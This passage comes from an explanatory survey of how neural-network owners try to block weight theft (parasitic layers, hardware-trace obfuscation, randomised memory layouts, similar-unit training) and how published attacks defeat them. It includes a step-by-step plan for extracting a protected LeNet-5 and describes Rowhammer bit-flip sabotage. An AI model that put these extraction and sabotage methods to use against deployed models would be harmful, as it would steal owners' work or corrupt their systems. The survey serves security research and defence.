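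In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the merging program removed every dummy neuron but did not restore the watermarks, because the original scale of each unit was lost. Recovering the watermarks requires comparing the result with the original network. A thief who wants a working copy doesn't need the original, since the scale and order of the units don't affect the network's function.

### Disguises for someone who watches the hardware

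An attacker may know neither the architecture nor the weights. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can observe a graphics processor while it runs the network. This attacker doesn't need to query the network, and records how long each operation takes, how much memory it reads and writes, and how it uses the cache. Beforehand, the attacker collects the same measurements from thousands of random networks and trains a program to infer a network's sequence of layers from them. With all three kinds of measurement, the program made almost no mistakes on unprotected networks.

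NeurObfuscator changes the trace by changing the computation. Its eight techniques include:

- **widening**, which duplicates some of a layer's units and adjusts the next layer to compensate,
- **branching**, which splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins or adds their results,
- **deepening**, which inserts a layer that computes the identity,
- **skipping**, which inserts a layer of zeros and adds its output to the existing one.

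All four changes leave the network's function as it was. A search program modelled on natural selection decides where to apply them within a time limit set by the owner. When they were applied to ResNet-18, a standard image network, the attacker's program predicted a sequence of layers that differed from the true one by 44 insertions, deletions and replacements, while running time rose by only 2%. In a separate test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 input and 93 output channels.

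Identity layers, the most similar of these changes to parasitic layers, had little effect for the running time they added. Deepening the network with them raised the running time of a single convolution by 39 to 89%, compared with 21 to 27% for branching into two. Li and colleagues got most of the effect from branching and from a technique that stops the compiler from merging successive operations.

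Later work found weaknesses in NeurObfuscator's changes. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) trains a program to recognise and undo them, which is possible because they are predictable and reversible. It then proposes a defence, ReDLock, to make the reversal harder. *ObfuNAS* (2022) argues that a thief who recovers only the disguised architecture can train it and may match or exceed the victim's accuracy.

A disguise like this could also indirectly hinder an attacker who sends queries. The extraction method of Carlini and colleagues requires knowing the architecture, and an attacker who reads it from a hardware trace would get the wrong number of layers. The outputs would still come from the original, smaller network, so an attacker who learns the true architecture some other way, or whose method works without it, could proceed as usual.

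*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) uses identity layers to defend against bit-flip attacks, which sabotage a network rather than steal its weights. In these attacks, someone who shares a computer with the network changes individual bits of its memory, often through Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by intensively accessing neighbouring memory rows. The attacker may already know the architecture, the weights and even the training data, but still needs to find the critical bits in memory, because these make up less than 0.01% of the total and random flips rarely do any harm.

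ObfusBFA moves the critical bits each time the computer loads the network, by inserting a random number of identity layers and units whose weights are all zero at random places. If 1,000 additional four-byte weights end up in front of a critical weight, that weight lies 4,000 bytes from where the attacker expects it. ObfusBFA also inserts instructions that do nothing into the program code.

Anyone with the modified file would recognise the zero-weight units at once, but Yan, Qiu and Zhang assume that the attacker has only the original file, and knows how the defence works but not the random numbers it uses. They also suggest generating new versions of the code regularly, for example every ten minutes, since flipping the right bits can take hours. As with NeurObfuscator, the added layers hide something real, in this case a memory address.

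### Swapping layers between queries

Parasitic layers alter the outputs, so varying these layers can also affect someone who sends queries. Chabanne and colleagues suggested that a server could change the parasitic networks between queries, but they measured only fixed ones.

Varying the parasitic network between queries can make the attacker's slope measurements useless. If the true slope is 8 and the attacker increases the input by one millionth, the output should rise by 0.000008. But if the two queries go through different parasitic networks whose outputs differ by 0.001, a difference too small to affect any prediction, the measured slope is about 1,008 or −992.

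The attacker can respond by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker averages n answers at each end of a step of length h, the slope has a standard error of

(σ/h) · √(2/n).

With σ = 0.001, estimating the slope to within 0.01 takes 20 billion answers at each end if the step is one millionth, but only 200 if the step is 0.01. Longer steps are therefore the better remedy, unless the network's surfaces are so close together that a long step would cross one.

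Averaging the outputs gives the attacker the average of all the versions, which may be useful to them. If the parasitic networks come after the victim's first layer, the first layer's surfaces are in the same place in every version, so their kinks remain after averaging. The surfaces of the parasitic networks differ from version to version. With ten equally likely versions, a surface that occurs in only one of them leaves a kink a tenth as strong in the average. Swapping could therefore help the attacker tell the first layer's surfaces from the added ones, which the defence was supposed to make difficult. Surfaces in the victim's later layers are less exposed because they shift slightly with every parasitic network in front of them.

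If there are only a few versions of the network, the attacker may not need to average their answers. Ten versions give ten different answers to the same query, and the attacker needs about 29 repetitions, on average, to see them all. If these answers are at least 0.0001 apart, and changing the input by one millionth moves each of them by only about 0.000008, the attacker can match each answer before the change with the same version's answer after it and measure each version's slope separately.

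Combining networks makes this much harder. A server that picks two different networks from a stock of 100 and inserts them at two fixed positions can produce 9,900 versions. According to Prosecution Insights, the claims in Idemia's first patent application include choosing how many networks to insert, so they cover such combinations.

### Letting the input decide

A server could pick the parasitic network using a cryptographic hash of the input, a string of digits that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A repeated query would then always return the same answer, which would prevent an attacker from averaging over different answers to it.

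Attackers can get around this by replacing the 200 repetitions at each end of the step with 200 slightly different inputs near that end. Even the smallest change to an input produces a completely different hash, while the true output hardly changes, so the disturbances average out as before. If the server instead used a coarser rule that assigned the same network to all inputs in a neighbourhood, the attacker could measure slopes inside that neighbourhood without any disturbance.

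Idemia's second patent application contains a hash, but its claims don't use it this way. The application, dated March 2022, covers a variant that uses autoencoders instead of the parasitic convolutional networks. The European Patent Office's *Method for Securely Using a First Neural Network on an Input Data* (2023) summarises it as inserting at least one autoencoder "trained to add a parasitic noise to its input" in front of a chosen layer.

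A US examiner reviewed the claims in a December 2025 office action, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Method for the Secure Use of a First Neural Network*. In claim 8, a hash of each training example determines the noise that the autoencoder should learn to add to that example. Claims 9 and 10 concern selecting autoencoders from a set and deciding how many to use, without making the selection depend on the input.

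The distinction matters because a trained autoencoder is a fixed function. Training is very unlikely to make it compute a cryptographic hash, so it will add almost the same noise to two inputs that are almost the same. Its slope is therefore as easy to measure as any other layer's. In another claim, the noise depends on the input, but the examiner points out that this was already true of the original parasitic layers.

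Guiga's thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, uses the autoencoders to defend against adversarial examples and reports that inserting them dynamically works against common attacks. Here too, an attacker can average over the versions by looking for one alteration that fools most of them.

### Hiding the input from an electromagnetic probe

*Parasite* applies variation to side channels, such as a chip's electromagnetic emission, which depends on the numbers the chip is processing. An attacker with a probe feeds the network many known inputs and records the emission as the chip multiplies an input u by an unknown weight w. For every candidate value of w, they calculate the products the chip would have computed and keep the candidate whose products correlate best with the recordings. Once they have the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs and use them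 to attack the second layer in the same way.

The calculation requires the exact value of u. If a parasitic network at the entrance adds an offset to u, and each run uses a different parasitic network, the attacker no longer knows which number the chip multiplied. The parasitic network doesn't need to create critical surfaces in this setting. Even a perfect noisy identity, which would be useless against queries, would conceal the input if its offset changed at every run.

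The test was a simulation that gave the attacker perfect measuring conditions, which the paper calls unrealistic. The attack targeted MobileNetV2, an image network designed for phones, which has an accuracy of 71.41%. With offsets of standard deviation 0.1, the extracted copy reached only 12.9%. With offsets of 0.01, it reached 71.41%, the same as the original. Even at 0.01, the recovered weights drifted further from the true ones with each layer, but not enough to reduce the copy's accuracy. The protection therefore depends heavily on the size of the offset, and a larger offset also puts the accuracy of the owner's network at greater risk.

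These results come from 128 recordings, and an attacker may be able to make more. If the known inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the offsets one of 0.1, the correlation between the number the attacker expects and the number the chip processes is still

0.3/√(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.95.

Correlation attacks cope with random disturbances by collecting more data, so the offsets may increase the number of recordings an attacker needs without stopping the attack. Real emissions are more complicated than this calculation assumes, and only an experiment with more recordings could show how long the defence delays an attacker.

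### How a related defence failed

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) attacked MACPruning, another defence that relies on random variation, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025. In a network's first layer, MACPruning always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy, but skips the multiplications for each of the others with a given probability, such as one half. Recordings from different runs therefore don't line up, and the attacker doesn't know which products have gone into a unit's running total.

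Casalino and colleagues found that the chip's power consumption reveals which pixels are important. In their implementation, which follows the published description, the program takes one path for important pixels, another for unimportant pixels it processes and a third for unimportant pixels it skips. Each path produces its own pattern of power consumption. An attacker can sort these patterns, cut out the sections for important pixels and join them into recordings that line up again.

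They tested this on a microcontroller running a small network with five units in its first layer, and targeted seven weights per unit. For each weight, they assumed the attacker had already recovered the preceding ones. The table shows how many weights they recovered from 50,000 recordings.

| Setting | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| No protection | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning, standard attack | 3 of 25 important weights |
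| MACPruning, attack with sorted recordings | 24 of 25 important weights |

The modified attack also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights that the researchers targeted. They had not planned for this, and attribute it to the chip leaking information about a weight while it processes the next one.

Rewriting the program to treat important and unimportant pixels alike would not solve the problem. Casalino and colleagues point out that an attacker could still see whether the chip skipped a pixel, and it never skips the important ones. If it skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a given one in 20 runs in a row is about one in a million, so a few dozen recordings would reveal which pixels are important.

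Casalino and colleagues attack only MACPruning and do not test parasitic layers. They cite *Parasite* in their introduction and in their survey of existing defences, where they note that such measures require extra time and energy. Their method can't be applied directly to a parasitic network, because the network disturbs every input value and leaves no untouched group for an attacker to pick out. But the victim's weights stay the same from run to run, so an attacker could start by collecting enough recordings for the changing offsets to average out.

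## Would inserted layers stop an attacker who expects them?

Inserted layers would probably slow such an attacker down, but they would not stop one who gets precise outputs. Chabanne and colleagues expected the attacker's extra work to be separating the artificial surfaces from the original ones. Since then, researchers have learned to extract deeper networks, convolutional layers and networks of unknown architecture, and an attacker facing parasitic layers would have to solve a mixture of these problems. No test of parasitic layers has been published, so the answer has to rest on how much work comparable networks take to extract and on reasoning through the attack.

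### Many regions, few units

An inserted layer can add many linear regions without adding much to the attacker's work. Increasing the number of lines in a plane from ten to fourteen nearly doubles the regions, but the attacker only has to find four more lines. Each line has two unknown numbers (its weights and bias up to a common factor), so the unknowns rise only from 20 to 28.

With more inputs the gap becomes enormous. LeNet-5, a version of LeNet that several recent attacks target, has 6,508 ReLU units and 1,024 inputs. One parasitic network adds up to 1,792 units. By Hanin and Rolnick's rough estimate of N<sup>d</sup>/d! regions for N units and d inputs, the number of regions grows by a factor of

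(8,300/6,508)<sup>1,024</sup> ≈ 10<sup>108</sup>.

The attacker needs on the order of N log N critical points, and that number grows by only about 31%. A search line passes through a few thousand regions at most, and the attacker never has to visit the others.

Even 31% overstates the added difficulty, because convolutional units share their weights. The 1,792 parasitic units use seven filters with 300 weights in total, compared with about 61,000 weights in LeNet-5. The attacker therefore faces a slightly larger network with four more layers.

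### What depth costs the attacker

Those four layers are the best argument for the defence. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for an exponential search for signs, but the signatures of deeper layers were still hard to recover. Foerster and colleagues spent 36 hours on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 units and recovered only 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer.

*Navigating the Deep* traces the failure to two causes, one of which is a shortage of equations. Suppose two first-layer units and three second-layer units are on near a critical point. Small changes to the input can then move the three second-layer outputs in at most two independent directions, so the attacker gets two equations for three unknown weights. In a network with eight units per layer, only about 6% of fourth-layer critical points determined a signature on their own. The attack now intersects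 the sets of possible solutions from pairs of points, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

The other cause is confusion between layers. Points from deeper layers can give matching signatures if the units between the two layers have the same on-off pattern at both points. Carlini and colleagues assumed such matches would almost never occur. To remove these deeper points, the improved attack predicts about 100 places where the surface should continue if it belongs to the current layer, and queries the network to check. It then discards groups that are small or that match many points already known to be from deeper layers.

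With these changes, the attack got through all eight hidden layers of two networks. Attacking the digit classifier, which has eight units per layer, took about 300 million queries and under two hours on a desktop processor. Attacking a classifier of the same depth and width for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. In both cases the attack recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copies had every relevant weight on only about three quarters of the input space. On a third network, with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer because the recovered numbers had become too imprecise.

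The digit classifier has 6,728 weights, so the attack used about 44,000 queries per weight. The 2020 attack used about 92 per weight on a network with two hidden layers. Some of the difference comes from the narrow layers, but the difference suggests that extra depth can make extraction take hundreds of times more queries. Any other four layers might have the same effect, whether or not they imitate a noisy identity.

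This extra work for the attacker is already shrinking. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) search along three parallel lines in one plane. A first-layer unit's surface cuts that plane in a straight line, so the three points where the search lines cross the surface also lie on a straight line. The crossings of a bent surface usually don't. The attacker can therefore pick out the first layer's points before computing most of the signatures. On the same kind of eight-layer digit classifier, the method needed 3.2% of the queries of earlier attacks for the first layer's signatures and 0.1% for the second layer's. The number of queries for the first layer's signatures scales with the number of inputs times the number of first-layer units, so inserting units in later layers hardly increases it.

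The attack also confuses layers less often in wider networks. *Navigating the Deep* tested the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 units. From 100,000 critical points, it found 189 groups of at least three matching signatures, and only three of them came from the wrong layer. In networks this wide, the slow part is intersecting the solution sets.

### Faint kinks, crowded kinks and rounding

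A network that barely changes its input tends to have faint kinks, and faint kinks are hard to locate. The attacker finds a kink by extending the straight pieces on either side until they meet. If a measured slope is wrong by e, the measurement lies a distance L from the kink, and the slope changes by s there, the computed position is off by about

e·L/s.

A slope change of 0.01 therefore gives a position error 100 times as large as a slope change of 1. *Navigating the Deep* handles this by leaving the flattest critical points out of the final calculation, which made the recovered first-layer weights of one network about three times as precise. The attacker can do the same here if each unit or filter also has some sharper critical points.

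Sharp kinks with small errors have to lie close together, which causes a different problem. Suppose a search line of length 1 crosses 1,000 of the victim's surfaces at random places, and a parasitic network adds 1,792 more. The table gives the share of critical points with no neighbour within one step on either side.

| Length of step | 1,000 surfaces | 2,792 surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| one millionth | 99.8% | 99.4% |
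| one thousandth | 13.5% | 0.4% |

Crowding hardly matters with 64-bit outputs, because the attacker can use the short step. With 32-bit outputs, the attacker may need the long step, and would then have to search about 36 times as many lines to find the same number of isolated points on the victim's surfaces. This estimate favours the defence because it assumes that every line crosses every added surface. Neighbouring surfaces with smaller changes of slope also do less damage. If a neighbour's change of slope is 1% of the victim unit's, it distorts the measured jump by about 1%.

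Rounding and added surfaces could reinforce each other. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding outputs to multiples of 2<sup>−31</sup> completely defeated the original 2020 attack, while changing the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. An attacker should be able to overcome such fine rounding by taking longer steps, since over a step of one hundredth it shifts the measured slope by at most 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. But each added surface makes a long step more likely to cross a surface where the slope changes.

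Abad and colleagues met this difficulty in ordinary networks. One of their refinements stretches each measurement over the longest possible interval within a linear region, and relies on a test of whether both ends are in the same region. At low precision the test accepts intervals that cross a border, and the refinement can then make the result worse. They call this test the main limitation of their refinements. Inserting many faint kinks would presumably make it fail more often.

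Low precision alone may be enough protection for now. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* considers the published query attacks inapplicable to its own large 16-bit convolutional networks. In such a network, inserted layers would hinder an attack that nobody has yet carried out. They would matter most at intermediate precision, where the attacker can still measure slopes but only over fairly long steps.

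### Convolutions and unknown architectures

In 2020 an owner could also hope that the attacker wouldn't know about the added layers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* removes much of that hope for convolutional networks, because the recovered weights reveal the architecture:

- Most weights in a convolutional unit's signature are zero, and the block of nonzero ones shows the size of the filter.
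- The distances between the blocks of different units show how far the filter moves at each step.
- Blocks cut off at the edge of the image show that the layer adds zeros around it.
- The number of different filters gives the number of output channels.

The method also detects pooling. Max-pooling creates extra kinks where two values in a window tie for the maximum, and the attacker can work out the window's size from the positions of these kinks. Average pooling takes the mean of each window, and the attacker identifies it from repeated blocks of equal numbers in the next layer's weights.

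The method found the correct architecture of every network tested. One was designed to be difficult, with different filter sizes, edge treatments and pooling in each of its three convolutional layers. For a small network with two convolutional layers, recovering the weights took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. Finding the architecture used about 214,000 of those same queries and 17 seconds of computing.

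Hiding the scores does not rule out extraction either. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can follow the border between two classes and look for bends, which occur where the border crosses a unit's critical surface. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovers signs this way, and estimates about 8.5 hours on a 256-core server for four hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network. It takes the bending points as given. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2024 paper's signature experiments also used information from inside the network.

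Chen and colleagues replaced the slowest step of the attack, grouping the bending points by unit. They compute an approximate signature for each point and compare the signatures' directions, instead of running a slow matrix calculation on every pair. For 2,000 points, this cut the grouping time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. In convolutional layers they group by filter instead of by unit, so points from all over the image help determine the same few weights.

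| Attack | What the attacker sees | Target | Recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Deep* | scores | 8 hidden layers of 8 units, digits | 99.7% of relevant weights | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| *Navigating the Deep* | scores | 8 hidden layers of 8 units, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% of relevant weights | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| *Extracting CNNs* | scores | 2 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected | architecture and weights | 1.5 million | 3 minutes |
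| Chen and colleagues | class only | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | class only | 4 hidden layers of 64 units | signatures of 2 layers and part of the third | 6.7 billion | 10.9 hours |

Of the networks attacked, LeNet-5 is the closest to those that Chabanne and colleagues tried to protect. The attack used only class labels and recovered the weights of both convolutional layers to within about 10<sup>−11</sup>. An earlier attack that used the scores needed only about 164 million queries for the same two layers, although it took 42 hours.

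### When labels alone are not enough

Depth may hinder attackers more when they see only the predicted class. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, question whether the 2024 attack, which requires observing every unit switch, runs in polynomial time. In trained networks they found units that stay on for practically every input, and the number of queries needed to observe one of these switch off grew exponentially with depth. If an attacker who sees only the class ignores even one such unit, the resulting error can prevent recovery of the next layer.

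Other researchers had treated such units as rare. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found some units that were always off in their trained network, but none that were always on. *Navigating the Deep* reports units that were almost always on, but the last layer's weights can absorb them when the attacker sees the scores.

Some units in parasitic layers may always be on, such as those whose filters have only positive weights. These units are useless by Chabanne and colleagues' reasoning, but they might hinder an attacker who sees only labels more than the units with kinks do.

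Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. A unit that never switches is a linear function of the layer before it, so the attacker can work out its effect from critical points in the next layer. The copy may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same answers as long as the unit stays on.

### Changing the shape of the kinks

An owner might also build the parasitic layers from smooth units, which have no kinks. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extracted networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other activation functions. These functions bend only in a narrow zone, so the attacker compares the almost straight parts on either side. For several of these functions, signatures were easier to recover than with ReLUs, and the attacker could also identify a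 function that the owner kept secret.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers other activation functions, including step functions, with and without access to scores. It suggests that mixing activation functions may improve security. Parasitic layers with a different activation from the victim's would create such a mixture, but neither result shows how much harder this would make extraction. By November 2026, attacks had also moved beyond image networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) presents an attack on one block of the kind that language models stack many times.

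### An attack on a protected network, step by step

This analysis is based on published methods, not on an experiment. Suppose the victim resembles LeNet-5 without pooling and returns its scores as 64-bit numbers. The owner has inserted one parasitic network without biases after the first convolutional layer and its ReLUs. It acts on 256 of the ReLU outputs, and the rest go straight to the second convolutional layer. The attacker knows how the defense is built but not the weights or the parasitic network's position.

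The attacker collects critical points by searching random lines for kinks, as they would on the unprotected network. They need about 31% more critical points, and some of the new ones are faint. At this precision, nearly all are isolated enough to measure.

An attacker who expects inserted layers can still recover the victim's first layer almost as if the defence were absent. The first layer's surfaces remain flat because nothing comes before them, while the parasitic surfaces bend where they cross first-layer surfaces. Duan and Tang's three lines distinguish the two. Lines that are close together may all meet a bent surface on one of its flat sections, so the attacker should also check a few distant points.

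If the owner inserts the parasitic network before the first layer's ReLUs, the first switches on the 256 selected channels belong to the parasitic units. The signatures of these units mix the victim's first-layer weights with the parasitic filter. The attacker can't read off the original weights directly, but the mixture computes the same function, so it works equally well in a copy.

To detect the inserted layer, the attacker now expresses each remaining critical point in terms of the first layer's outputs. A unit in LeNet-5's second convolutional layer has up to 150 nonzero weights, while a unit in the first parasitic layer has at most 25, and these weights repeat from unit to unit. *Extracting CNNs* relies on such patterns.

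The published method assumes that a layer treats all its inputs alike, so the attacker has to adapt it. They can add units that copy the outputs that bypass the parasitic network. If the owner picked the 256 outputs at random, neighbours in the 16-by-16 square are no longer neighbours in the image. The attacker can work out the arrangement from the overlaps between windows, since two adjacent 5-by-5 windows share 20 of their 25 inputs. This is a new problem, but it looks much easier than the extraction itself.

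The first parasitic layer has 512 units but only two filters. Grouping by filter, as Chen and colleagues do, lets the attacker combine critical points from anywhere in the square to compute each filter. The filters have no biases, so if the attacker computes a bias from a critical point and it isn't close to zero, the point probably belongs to another layer.

The signs are trivial to recover, although they once seemed the strongest obstacle. All units that share a filter share its sign, so there are only four combinations to try in each of the first three parasitic layers and two in the last. The brute-force search of 2020 would be fast enough.

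In the remaining parasitic layers, the attacker faces the shortage of equations that *Navigating the Deep* describes, though it should be milder than in narrow networks. A unit in the second parasitic layer depends on 50 outputs of the previous layer, which depend on a 9-by-9 window of the victim's outputs. If half of all units are on, about 25 weights remain unknown at a given critical point, and the input can vary in up to about 40 directions. Where these directions don't give enough equations, the attacker can intersect the solutions from several critical points.

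Some parasitic units may never switch between active and inactive, and later weights can absorb their effect. If a whole parasitic layer is linear on every input it receives, the attacker merges it into the next layer without learning that it was there. Batch normalisation makes little difference because, after training, it only rescales each filter and adds a bias.

**Recovering the rest of the victim.** The attack is most likely to fail at this stage. LeNet-5 has four hidden layers, and with the inserted layers, its last ones lie behind about seven others. Rounding errors grow with each layer. *Navigating the Deep* names these errors as the main remaining limitation of complete attacks, and they stopped its own attack at the seventh layer of its 16-unit network. The paper offers partial remedies, such as rescaling the equations before solving them, which made the partial weights in one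 layer about ten times as precise. An experiment is needed to show whether these remedies are sufficient for a network with parasitic layers.

### A shortcut through the near-identity

Because the parasitic layers barely change their input, an attacker who runs into trouble can ignore them and compute the victim's next layer directly from the first. The resulting signatures will be slightly wrong and will vary a little between critical points, so the strict matching rule of 2020 would reject most of them.

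A looser rule based on direction should still work. Suppose the parasitic layers disturb a signature of 150 weights by 10% of its length, in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between the true and disturbed signatures is about 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995. For two unrelated signatures of 150 weights, the cosine is typically around 1/√150 ≈ 0.08, so the attacker can easily distinguish a disturbed copy of a signature from an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues already group approximate signatures by direction, and Wu and colleagues broke another defence by changing only the grouping rule.

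Averaging over many critical points would reduce the random part of the disturbance. The parasitic layers do not compute the exact identity, so a consistent distortion would remain. The attacker would then recover approximate weights, which may be all they need.

### Copying the layers or leaving them out

An attacker who only wants a working copy can copy the parasitic layers too, rather than filter out the artificial surfaces, because the owner has already accepted the protected network's accuracy and the attacker presumably will as well. The extra layers add some time to the attack and require a little more computation afterwards.

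The attacker can also leave out the extra surfaces, which introduces small errors. For example, a copy that omits the kink in u + 0.01·ReLU(u − 1) is off by at most 0.02 for u up to 3. The attacker can then reduce such errors by briefly training the copy on the victim's outputs.

In a similar test, described in *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered part of a network's weights, kept the recovered directions fixed and trained the rest on predicted classes. For their two smallest artificial networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. For two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56% and 58%, but still better than training an imitation from scratch.

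These figures favour the attacker, because the recovery stage used gradients and other information from inside the victim, and the victims had no inserted layers. Partial weights can give training a better start, but in this experiment they did not lead to a nearly faithful copy on real images. An attacker facing parasitic layers would start with more complete weights if the shortcut through the near-identity works, and with much less if it doesn't.

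### Could any added layers make extraction hard in principle?

Several theorems are relevant here, and they support different answers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues mention a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether any three-unit network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. But that result applies to a fixed list, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can look for kinks and probably avoid this difficulty.

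An attacker who can choose the inputs can provably extract some shallow networks. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the positions of the surfaces. It also covers many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first layer has fewer units than both the input and the second layer. These guarantees don't automatically extend to parasitic layers. A parasitic network has four layers, and conditions of this kind may exclude special arrangements such as filters that repeat across the image and have no biases.

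Greater depth can make extraction hard. In 2022 Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth from label queries, in which the algorithm chooses inputs and sees the network's numerical outputs. This is much like the situation of an attacker extracting weights.

A simplified construction shows why such networks exist. It starts with a function g that uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into 0 or 1, and whose output nobody can predict without the key. Cryptographers have good candidates for g. ReLU layers can compute it, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when the bits a and b are both 1, and 1 − a flips a.

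An attacker could try to get around this by sending fractions instead of bits. The designer therefore adds two things in front of g:

- a ramp that rounds each input to 0 below 0.45 and to 1 above 0.55,
- a penalty that is zero below 0.3 and above 0.7, but very large between 0.4 and 0.6.

The network returns ReLU(g − penalty). If any input lies on the ramp, the penalty forces the output to zero. Otherwise the rounding is exact, and the output depends only on the known penalty and the value of g at one string of bits. The attacker therefore learns nothing from sending fractions that they couldn't have learned by sending bits, so predicting the network is as hard as predicting g.

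Under the theorem, some weights make extraction hard, but the designer has to choose them to hide a key. A layer trained to approximate the identity has no such key. Parasitic filters have 300 weights, trained to approximate a very simple function. That training doesn't reward unpredictability, and the layers' outputs are easy to predict approximately because they are designed to be close to the inputs.

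An owner could instead build a deliberately hard function g into the victim, for example by adding 0.001·g to one of its scores. An exact copy would then be as hard to obtain as the key. But g is constant over large parts of the input space, so it doesn't change the slopes there. The attacker could measure the victim's weights in those parts and obtain a copy whose scores are wrong by at most 0.001. If g changed over much shorter distances, it would act like noise, which the attacker can reduce by taking longer steps and averaging.

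The same limit applies to every inserted function that stays close to the identity. Even if the function is hard to compute exactly, the victim network without it is already a good approximation of the protected network. That hardness would protect something valuable only if the function influenced the predictions themselves, and the owner would have to build or train the victim around it.

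## How have other defences against weight recovery fared?

Researchers have tested two other defences against attackers who expected them, and both lost much of their effect. One trains the units in a layer to resemble each other, and the other rounds the network's outputs. Each completely stopped an existing attack until researchers changed how the attack sorted its observations or measured slopes.

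### Making the units alike

The 2020 attack works because it can catch a single unit switching on or off. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to make units switch together instead. They train the network with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between the weights of units in the same layer).

The ordinary loss rewards correct predictions, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to that loss. Kurian and Aysu describe comparing every pair of units, which gives 28 pairs in a layer of eight, but their formula sums only the seven differences between neighbours in the list. An owner can limit the penalty to some of the pairs or to the first layer. Kurian and Aysu argue that the first layer is enough, because an attacker needs its outputs to recover the second. The method adds no units, so the finished network runs as fast as one trained without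 the penalty.

In the two-unit example that illustrated the attack, P computes 2x + y − 4 and feeds the output with weight 3. Suppose the network also has a near-twin of P, called T, which computes 2x + 1.1y − 4.2 and feeds the output with weight 5. If one step switches both units on, the slope jumps by

3 · (2, 1) + 5 · (2, 1.1) = (16, 8.5).

The ratio of the two entries is about 0.53. The correct ratio is 0.5 for P and 0.55 for T, so the attacker gets a signature that belongs to neither.

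Kurian and Aysu explain the idea with two identical units, but the attack still works when the units are identical. If T were an exact copy of P, the jump would be 8 · (2, 1), which has the correct ratio, and a single unit with a connecting weight of 8 could replace both. The defence can therefore only work if the units are similar but not identical.

Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on 13 small networks with first layers of 8 to 128 units, six trained on random data and seven on MNIST digits. Extracting the unprotected versions took between 14 minutes and 4 hours. They counted a protected network as secure if the attack had still not succeeded after 48 hours, and all 13 met this standard. The effect on the accuracy of the seven digit classifiers ranged from a loss of 0.92% to a gain of 0.83%.

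Kurian and Aysu's extraction times probably cover only the first layer. They list 12,560 parameters for digit classifiers with two, three and eight hidden layers of 16 units, and that is the size of the first layer alone. Foerster and colleagues, whose attack they used, did not get past the fourth layer of such an eight-layer network in 36 hours.

Chabanne and colleagues proposed parasitic layers as a defence against the 2020 cryptanalytic extraction attack. Five years later, Kurian and Aysu called their own method against the same attack the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction, a claim Kurian repeated in NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*. Kurian and Aysu's paper cites MimosaNet but not Chabanne and colleagues, and it mentions extra layers as an alternative that slows the network down. Their method may still be the first that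 anyone tested by running an extraction attack.

### A probability that measures the wrong thing

Kurian and Aysu also estimate how likely an attack is to succeed without running one for days. Their estimate is the chance that a random input falls between the critical surfaces of two units, where one unit is on and the other is off. For the digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017.

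An attacker, however, searches for kinks instead of choosing inputs at random. Along the line y = 0, P switches at x = 2 and T at x = 2.1. A random x between −128 and 127 has only a 0.04% chance of falling between them, but a search along the line finds both kinks. At x = 2, a step of one millionth switches P and leaves T off.

The two units switch together only near the point where their surfaces cross, at x = 1 and y = 2. An attacker who steps one millionth to either side along x has to be within about 0.00002 of y = 2 to switch both. Wu and colleagues give the general condition that a step switches a second unit only if it changes that unit's weighted sum by more than the sum's distance from zero. Unless the sum is exactly zero, a small enough step always avoids switching the second unit, however similar the weights are.

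Wu and colleagues measured how often units switched together in practice by running the usual search for critical points on six protected digit classifiers and using the true weights to check which units switched. They tried 1,571 directions at each point, or about 1.6 million steps in total for each step size. No step of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer units. At 0.0001, 15 steps did, all in the same network. It happened in all six networks only at 0.001, and in at most 3.4% of steps.

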